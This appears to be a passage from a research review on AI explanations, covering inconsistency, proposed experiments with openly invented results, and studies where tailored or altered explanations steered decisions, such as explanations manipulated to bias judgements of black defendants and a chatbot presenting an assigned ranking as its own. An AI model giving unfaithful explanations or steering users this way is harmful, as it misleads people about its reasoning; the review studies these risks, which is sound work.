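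The hidden instruction exaggerates the problem. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid it too well, and it appeared in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. People generally spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own view as on one that didn't. Those who decided in less than 2 seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, possibly because harder cases took longer. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the suggestions, close to the AI's own 73%. They could have achieved this by following the AI without reading its reasons.

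In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on any of Theta's sources. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, although more careful people may have been more likely to click.

If Ana skims her letter, she may remember only the first reason. A complete letter could then leave her with the same false belief as one that mentioned only her debt. Researchers should therefore have people read explanations at their normal speed. They should also include a question that people can answer only if they read the explanation, because otherwise they may conclude that two explanations are equally good when nobody read either.

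### When inconsistency is a useful warning

People judge inconsistency more harshly in software than in other people. In Swamy (2025), *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, 15 experts in teaching and learning considered three students, each assessed by two teaching assistants and, in a separate version, by two AI models. The first student's two assessments had the same prediction and slightly different reasons. The second's had the same prediction but completely different reasons, and the third's had different predictions as well. The experts' trust in the teaching assistants stayed about the same across the three students, but their trust in the models fell as the differences grew.

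The experts knew that both models were 96.65% accurate and had the same information as the assistants, but 40% still said that the models lacked a complete picture of the student. Some preferred the assistants' empathy and experience, and 13% said that disagreement between people is more acceptable. The study had only 15 experts and three invented students, so it gives little idea of how large this double standard is elsewhere. It also measured trust without a right answer to compare against, so it can't show whether the experts trusted too much or too little.

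The drop in trust is partly reasonable. A teacher wants to know why the student is struggling, and if the explanations of two equally accurate models differ, neither is enough to answer that question. Each explanation may still be true of its own model, because accurate models can use different features. Two human assistants who gave different reasons would also leave the teacher's question unanswered, so the experts may have been too forgiving of people.

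*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) argues that developers should minimize apparent inconsistency in AI agents. If an agent draws a chart by different methods on different occasions, its user may be unsure whether it did the job or could do it again, and is likely to trust it less over time. This is a good argument when the agent is reliable and the variation is harmless, but users should trust an unreliable agent less, and visible inconsistency may be their only evidence that it is unreliable.

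In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. One participant asked whether Tesla launched its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first gave the car's launch date as 2008 and later as 2006. The participant noticed the change, checked the individual facts over three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer. If ChatGPT had repeated its first date, the participant would have had less reason to check.

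People can also misinterpret how similar or varied a model's responses are. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants saw ten responses to the same prompt. One participant thought similar responses indicated reliability, although ten responses from one model can all contain the same mistake. Another said that disagreement would reduce their trust, but also thought that varied responses showed how much the model knew.

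Whether to remove an inconsistency therefore depends on how one removes it. With LIME, drawing more samples reduces the random error, while fixing the seed only hides it. A language model could make its explanation about Brazil consistent by correcting its answer or by inventing a larger population for Brazil. The second change would improve the consistency score but leave the reader with no warning that the answer is wrong. Training a model to stick to its first answer, even when that answer is wrong, risks the same result. If a provider cannot remove the cause, it could tell the user that repeated runs gave different reasons and explain what that means.

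### Comparing what two groups believe

None of the studies above compared two groups by giving them different explanations of the same decisions and then asking them the same questions about the model. Such a test would show directly whether giving users different explanations leaves them with conflicting beliefs about the model. The design proposed below combines the methods of those studies, and its results are invented.

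1. The researchers choose a model whose behaviour they know, such as the bank's formula.
2. They assign people at random to three groups. All three learn Ana's figures and that the bank refused her. One group also hears that owing 4 thousand less would have been enough, and another that earning 6 thousand more would have been enough. The third hears no explanation.
3. Everyone predicts the bank's decision on the same new applications, such as Ana's with an income of 36, Ana's with a debt of 8, and Ana's with an income of 33 and a debt of 10. The bank would accept all three, so the researchers add others that it would refuse.
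4. Everyone then answers the same direct questions, including whether income matters to the bank's decision. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "I can't tell".

The predictions come first because a question about income suggests that income might matter. Suppose the direct question produces these answers.

| Does income matter? | No explanation | "Owe 4 less" | "Earn 6 more" |
|---|---|---|---|
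| Yes (correct) | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| No | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| I can't tell | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The debt explanation is true, but it tripled the share of people who wrongly believe that income is irrelevant. If it had instead moved people from "yes" to "I can't tell", it would have made them less certain without giving them a false belief. A test that offered only "yes" and "no" could not distinguish these effects.

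The researchers would also need a noise floor, because people who read the same explanation disagree too. In this example, two people from different explanation groups give opposite yes-or-no answers 29% of the time, compared with an average of 16% for two people from the same group. The researchers also have to compare every answer with the model's real behaviour, because both groups could agree on a false belief.

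Loans may be too familiar for a first test. Most people already assume that banks consider income, so prior knowledge could hide the effect of the explanation. A test using an invented score with unfamiliar features would be more sensitive, and a second test with loans could then show whether the effect persists despite prior knowledge. The researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false beliefs from 10% to 30%, and nearly 700 in each group for a rise from 10% to 15%.

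The same test could check whether adding a sentence to the explanation fixes the problem. A fourth group could be told that owing 4 thousand less would have been enough, followed by "This is one of several changes that would have worked." If only about 10% of that group thought income was irrelevant, the bank could keep tailoring its explanations as long as it included that sentence. If the figure stayed near 30%, the bank would have to mention income to everyone.

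## Testing whether tailored explanations steer decisions

An explanation can steer someone who understands it perfectly. Suppose Ana pays off 4,000 of her debt and the bank accepts her. She can borrow 10,000 at 6% interest over three years, paying 304 a month and 952 in total interest, or over five years, paying 193 a month and 1,600 in total. Neither choice is a mistake. The bank's software recommends the five-year loan. It shows Ana, whose budget is tight, an explanation about the lower monthly payment, and shows Dora one about how a longer loan would let her keep her savings. Both explanations may be true, but more customers may take the five-year loan than if everyone had read the same one.

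Steering means moving a person's decision by changing the explanation while the advice and the evidence stay the same.

### Holding the advice fixed

To isolate steering, an experiment has to vary the explanation and nothing else:

1. People make a decision without the AI.
2. They see the AI's advice with one of several explanations, which the researchers assign at random. The advice and the evidence do not depend on the assignment.
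3. They decide again.

The effect is then a difference between two shifts:

steering effect = shift toward the advice with the tailored explanation − shift toward the advice with the standard explanation

If 20% of people switch to the five-year loan after the standard explanation and 35% switch after a tailored one, tailoring accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. The 20% might have switched because of the advice, or because someone asked them twice.

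If the advice can be wrong, researchers also have to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions improved overall, but the explanations did not help people spot the errors. Researchers can't make this comparison for a choice like Ana's, so they can measure only whether people changed their minds.

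### Showing people their own criteria

One way to tailor an explanation is to claim that the AI cares about the same things as the user. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) tested this in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* with 167 people and three kinds of prediction: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want to see a date again.

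Participants first made decisions without the AI, and the researchers estimated from their answers which criteria each of them used. Each participant then worked through 50 cases, making an initial decision, seeing the AI's prediction and explanation, and making a final decision. The predictions were always the AI's original ones. The explanations came from a blend:

criteria shown = α × the user's criteria + (1 − α) × the AI's criteria

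The weight α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with ten cases at each level. An invented example for the income task shows how the blend works.

| | Education | Working hours | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's criteria (α = 0) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| α = 0.25 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| α = 0.75 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The user's criteria (α = 1) | 20% | 70% | 10% |

At 0.75, the user reads that working hours mattered twice as much as education, when the reverse is true.

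In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. In the dating task, agreement had already risen at 0.25. In the example, an α of 0.25 leaves education in first place, so an explanation may not need to reverse the AI's priorities to have an effect. Yang and colleagues also found that people differed less in how susceptible they were as the explanations moved towards their own criteria. A provider using this technique would therefore have less need to look for unusually suggestible customers.

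In the recidivism task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most clearly at 0.75 and above, even as the explanations became less faithful. Yang and colleagues see a risk of unconscious overreliance, although decisions had not shifted by the end of the experiment. Similarly, *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people who labelled news articles with an AI's help became more confident even when the AI's prediction differed from the reference label.

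Agreement could have stayed steady in the recidivism task because people were wary of AI advice in general, so it doesn't show that they see through altered explanations when the stakes are high. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which used the same three kinds of task, notes that people are known to rely too little on AI advice when predicting recidivism. Other altered explanations have changed decisions about defendants. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) gave everyone the same AI predictions but altered some of the explanations to bias people against black defendants. People who saw those explanations made significantly more unfair predictions, measured by the gap between black and white defendants in how often people wrongly expected them to reoffend.

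### Fitting the argument to the person

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) kept the evidence the same and varied how the AI argued from it. They asked 240 Americans with stock-market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each was presented with market data, a case for investing and a case against. Participants' first rankings included all six possible orders, so there was no obvious answer.

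Each participant then discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned by rotation, regardless of the participant's own view. In every condition, it used the same company information and went through the same six steps, from stating its ranking to a final summary. In half the conversations, the AI matched its style to the participant's personality, for example by adjusting the length of its replies and how much it hedged. Independently of this, in half the conversations it fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, and had to connect every reply to a concrete fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household.

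The reported totals give the share of people who changed their ranking in each of the four groups of 60.

| | Plain style | Style matched to personality |
|---|---|---|
| Argument not fitted to circumstances | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Argument fitted to circumstances | 55.0% | 63.3% |

More than a quarter of people changed their minds without any tailoring, so the comparison group is essential. Across the two styles combined, fitting the argument to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their minds from 35.0% to 59.2%.

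People also moved towards the AI's ranking, not just away from their own. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each stock would have to move to turn one into the other. Someone who ranks three stocks B, A, C when the AI ranks them A, B, C is at a distance of 2, and moves by 2 if they adopt the AI's order. On average, people moved 0.98 towards the AI without fitted arguments and 1.48 with them. The odds of a larger movement were about twice as high with fitted arguments (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

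Matching the AI's style to each person did not reliably change rankings. More people reconsidered with the matched style (53.3%) than without it (40.8%), but this difference was not significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The average movement towards the AI was almost identical, at 1.22 with the matched style and 1.25 without it. However, the style matching was a weaker form of tailoring than the fitted arguments. On a scale from 1 to 7, it raised people's sense that the AI communicated in a way suited to them from 4.72 to 5.23, while the fitted arguments raised their sense that its advice was about them from 3.39 to 5.57. A more noticeable style match might have had a larger effect.

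People who heard the fitted arguments rated the AI about the same as everyone else did. They rated its ranking 5.42 out of 7 for correctness, compared with 5.38 for everyone else, and the researchers found no detectable change in ratings of its intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or the quality of its responses. A company that monitored only customer ratings would have missed the effect on decisions. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they rated it less correct.

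Fitting the arguments made no difference on a second measure, which limits how much to read into the changed rankings. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices shifted in the AI's favour by 27.4 points without fitted arguments and 27.6 with them. Perhaps fitting mainly changed the order of stocks that people already rated about equally. Participants also had no money at stake, and ranked the stocks again immediately after the conversation.

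### Changing only the tone

Tone seems to be the most harmless part of an explanation to adapt. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) had people rate the same items three times. People first rated the items without an explanation, then with one in a neutral tone, and finally with one in an assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. One group read the neutral tone again in the last round to control for repetition.

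| Task | People | Overall effect of tone |
|---|---|---|
| How much they wanted to see an invented film | 292 | none detected |
| How far they agreed with a controversial proposal | 338 | significant for agreement and confidence |
| How likely a defendant was to reoffend | 215 | none detected for the prediction, significant for confidence |

For the controversial proposals, the change in agreement after a humorous explanation differed significantly from the change after a neutral, formal or authoritative one. In the film task, older participants tended to raise their ratings after a formal advertisement and lower them after a romantic one, with age correlations of 0.31 and −0.31. A bank that measured only the average effect of a new tone could therefore find none, even if the tone shifted two groups of customers' decisions in opposite directions. These links with age came from many comparisons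 and only just reached significance, so they need replication.

It is also hard to change the tone of a text without changing its content. In one of Okoso and colleagues' examples, a drink-driving offence raises a defendant's risk "slightly" in the neutral version but "moderately" in the formal one. A language model that rewrites a bank's letters for different customers could make the same kind of change, and the customers would then receive different facts.

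### When steering misleads although no answer is wrong

Steering can mislead people even when their decision has no right answer, as when Ana takes the five-year loan or an investor prefers company A. An explanation contains claims about the AI as well as about the options, and those claims can be false.

Yang and colleagues' altered explanations were unfaithful to the model, regardless of how they affected users' decisions. A user who read that working hours ranked first among the AI's criteria had a false belief about those criteria and would predict the AI's behaviour badly in other cases. The same is true in the dating task, even if the decision there is subjective.

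Rahman and colleagues' AI could be accurate about every company and still mislead people about why it recommended a particular order. It presented the assigned ranking as its own judgement. If it told someone that company A came first because they wanted an investment that would last, they could reasonably infer that a person with other priorities would have heard a different ranking. In fact, that person could have heard the same ranking with a different argument. Some participants probably did draw this inference. The questions that rose from 3.39 to 5.57 asked partly whether the recommendations seemed tailored to them, and the recommendations were not. The questions also asked whether the AI had used information about them, which it had, so the size of the misunderstanding is unclear. (The researchers told everyone afterwards that they had assigned the ranking in advance.)

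A provider who wants to argue this way can almost always find a suitable reason, because the same value can support opposite choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who puts family first and has been offered a promotion. An adviser can tell the parent to refuse because being present is how they care for their children, or to accept because the money will provide for the children.

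Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people, showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, and asked which adviser they would rather consult. The first adviser shared the participant's values and recommended the choice those values favoured. The second recommended the same choice for other reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice, and people picked it most often, 40% of the time. Reasons that match a person's values can apparently make an adviser attractive even when it recommends against the choice those values favour. But the study measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they changed their decision, and people who ask for advice may want to hear the other side from someone who understands their priorities. When participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted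 towards the first adviser.

Steering therefore misleads people when it depends on a false belief about the options, the model or the reason for the recommendation. The wording alone is not enough to tell whether this has happened. Suppose Ana's loan software displays, "We recommend the five-year loan because the payments fit your budget." This explanation is accurate if the software recommends the three-year loan to people with larger budgets, but misleading if it recommends the five-year loan to everyone because the bank earns more interest. An auditor could check by changing the budget in Ana's application and running the software again.

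The remaining case is steering by emphasis alone, where the person believes nothing false. Hearing about the monthly payment may remind Ana of something she cares about, or it may distract her from the extra 648 in interest. A tester could check by showing her the best case for the three-year loan and asking again. If she changes back at once, her decision depended on what the first explanation left out. Rahman and colleagues' participants had some protection of this kind, because the case against each company stayed available on the screen, but many still changed their rankings. None of these experiments tested whether people would keep their new decisions after hearing an equally well-tailored argument for another choice.

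### The case for guiding people deliberately

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) argue that explanations should steer people toward better decisions while leaving them free to choose otherwise, an idea known as libertarian paternalism. They point out that showing every available explanation can overload people and make their decisions worse. A system that predicts how users will react can choose what to show or stress, as X-Selector did with its stock traders. Because the user still makes the decision, Fukuchi and Yamada expect this to be less risky than letting the AI act alone, and to let people reject its mistakes.

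The argument has some merit, because every explanation has to put something first. If the order affects decisions, a provider influences them whether or not it considers the effect. There is also evidence that guidance can improve decisions. When Li and Yin altered explanations to encourage people to accept predictions that were probably right and reject those that were probably wrong, people were significantly more accurate in three of four tasks than with ordinary LIME and SHAP explanations.

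Fukuchi and Yamada's own evidence comes from a game in which people traded shares for 45 virtual days with a robot's help. The robot stressed some explanations by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes. The system chose which explanations to stress, aiming to bring players' trades closer to the ones it recommended. Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 players into four groups by how they had traded.

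| Group | Players | How they traded | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | closely followed the recommended trades | highest |
| Cautious | 10 | traded little and chose their own moments | second |
| Delayed | 14 | followed the recommendations, but too late when the system sold quickly | third |
| Contrarian | 11 | at first traded against the recommendations | lowest |

Their conclusion that the system respected freedom of choice doesn't follow from this variety, because people would also react to a lie in different ways. That some resisted shows only that the influence was not overwhelming. The grouping also doesn't show what effect the robot's emphasis had, because the players who followed the AI might have traded the same way without that emphasis.

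The recommended trades were also profitable in this game, so following them was bound to look like a good decision. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that they still need to test whether people would escape the influence of an unreliable system. X-Selector's weaker results with poor forecasts are some reason to doubt that they would. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest a stronger push for people who react too slowly and a weaker one for contrarians. But slow and stubborn users are the least likely to follow the AI when it is wrong, and a stronger push would remove some of that protection.

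The most serious objection is that the freedom to reject guidance protects people much less if they cannot tell which guidance to reject. Li and Yin also found that the technique that made people more accurate could make them less fair, depending on the target the researchers chose. Besides the unfair predictions about black defendants, the harmful version made decisions significantly more unfair to women in the income task and to left-leaning texts in a task about detecting bias. People rated both the harmful and helpful versions as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than ordinary explanations. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. The similar ratings are weaker evidence of this than answers to a direct question would be, but they mean that user feedback of this kind would not alert anyone to the harmful version.

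Deliberate guidance is easiest to defend when decisions have right answers, tests show that the guidance improves them even when the AI is sometimes wrong, and the explanations are true. Li and Yin's helpful version meets only some of these conditions, because it improved decisions by misrepresenting how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. When there is no right answer, as with Ana's loan, a provider cannot show that it has steered people to a better decision. It could show that the decision fits the aims people stated beforehand, but it would have to ask about those aims rather than assume them.

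### What disclosure can achieve

After the experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants how they had adjusted the explanations and asked what they thought. In the high-stakes context, 71.8% objected to the adjustment, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. People were more willing to accept adjustment in the subjective task, but they still wanted disclosure, so customers' acceptance of tailoring doesn't justify a provider in keeping it secret.

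These answers show what people think they are owed, but not whether disclosure would protect them. Three experiments on AI-written text, reviewed by Rahman and colleagues, give good reason to doubt that it would. Matz and colleagues found that telling people a message came from a language model and was matched to their personality did not eliminate its persuasive effect. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence, even on people who believed the label. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a biased writing assistant did not eliminate its effect on their attitudes. Disclosure may have weakened the effect in the first and third experiments, but none of the three suggests that a notice is enough.

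In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people recognized the tailoring without being notified of it. Those who heard tailored arguments also reported more influence on their decisions (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but still moved towards the AI. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognize influence without resisting it. It could also mean that some people found the argument relevant, changed their minds and accurately reported why. Resisting the argument makes sense only if there is a reason to distrust it, and nobody was told before making a final decision that the researchers had assigned the AI's ranking in advance. The experiment therefore cannot show what a more informative disclosure would have done.

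Rahman and colleagues recommend telling people which outcome the AI is promoting, whose interests it serves and how their personal information changed the argument. They also suggest letting people remove that information and see an untailored version. Ana would learn very little from a notice that said "This explanation has been personalized", but reading "We recommend this loan to all customers, and the bank earns 648 more from it than from the three-year loan" would correct the belief that could mislead her.

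Disclosure cannot justify altered explanations like those of Yang and colleagues. To correct a user who thinks that working hours mattered most, the provider would have to say that education did, and would then have no honest reason to show the altered version. Yang and colleagues therefore call for both disclosure and ways to verify explanations.

The fixed-advice design could test all this directly. Researchers could give everyone the same recommendation and compare four explanations: a standard one, a tailored one, a tailored one with a general notice, and a tailored one that states why the AI made the recommendation and gives the best argument for another choice. If the general notice left the steering effect unchanged and the fuller disclosure reduced it, regulators would know which kind to require. If neither reduced it, researchers would still need to find out whether people were misled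 or were persuaded by arguments they understood.
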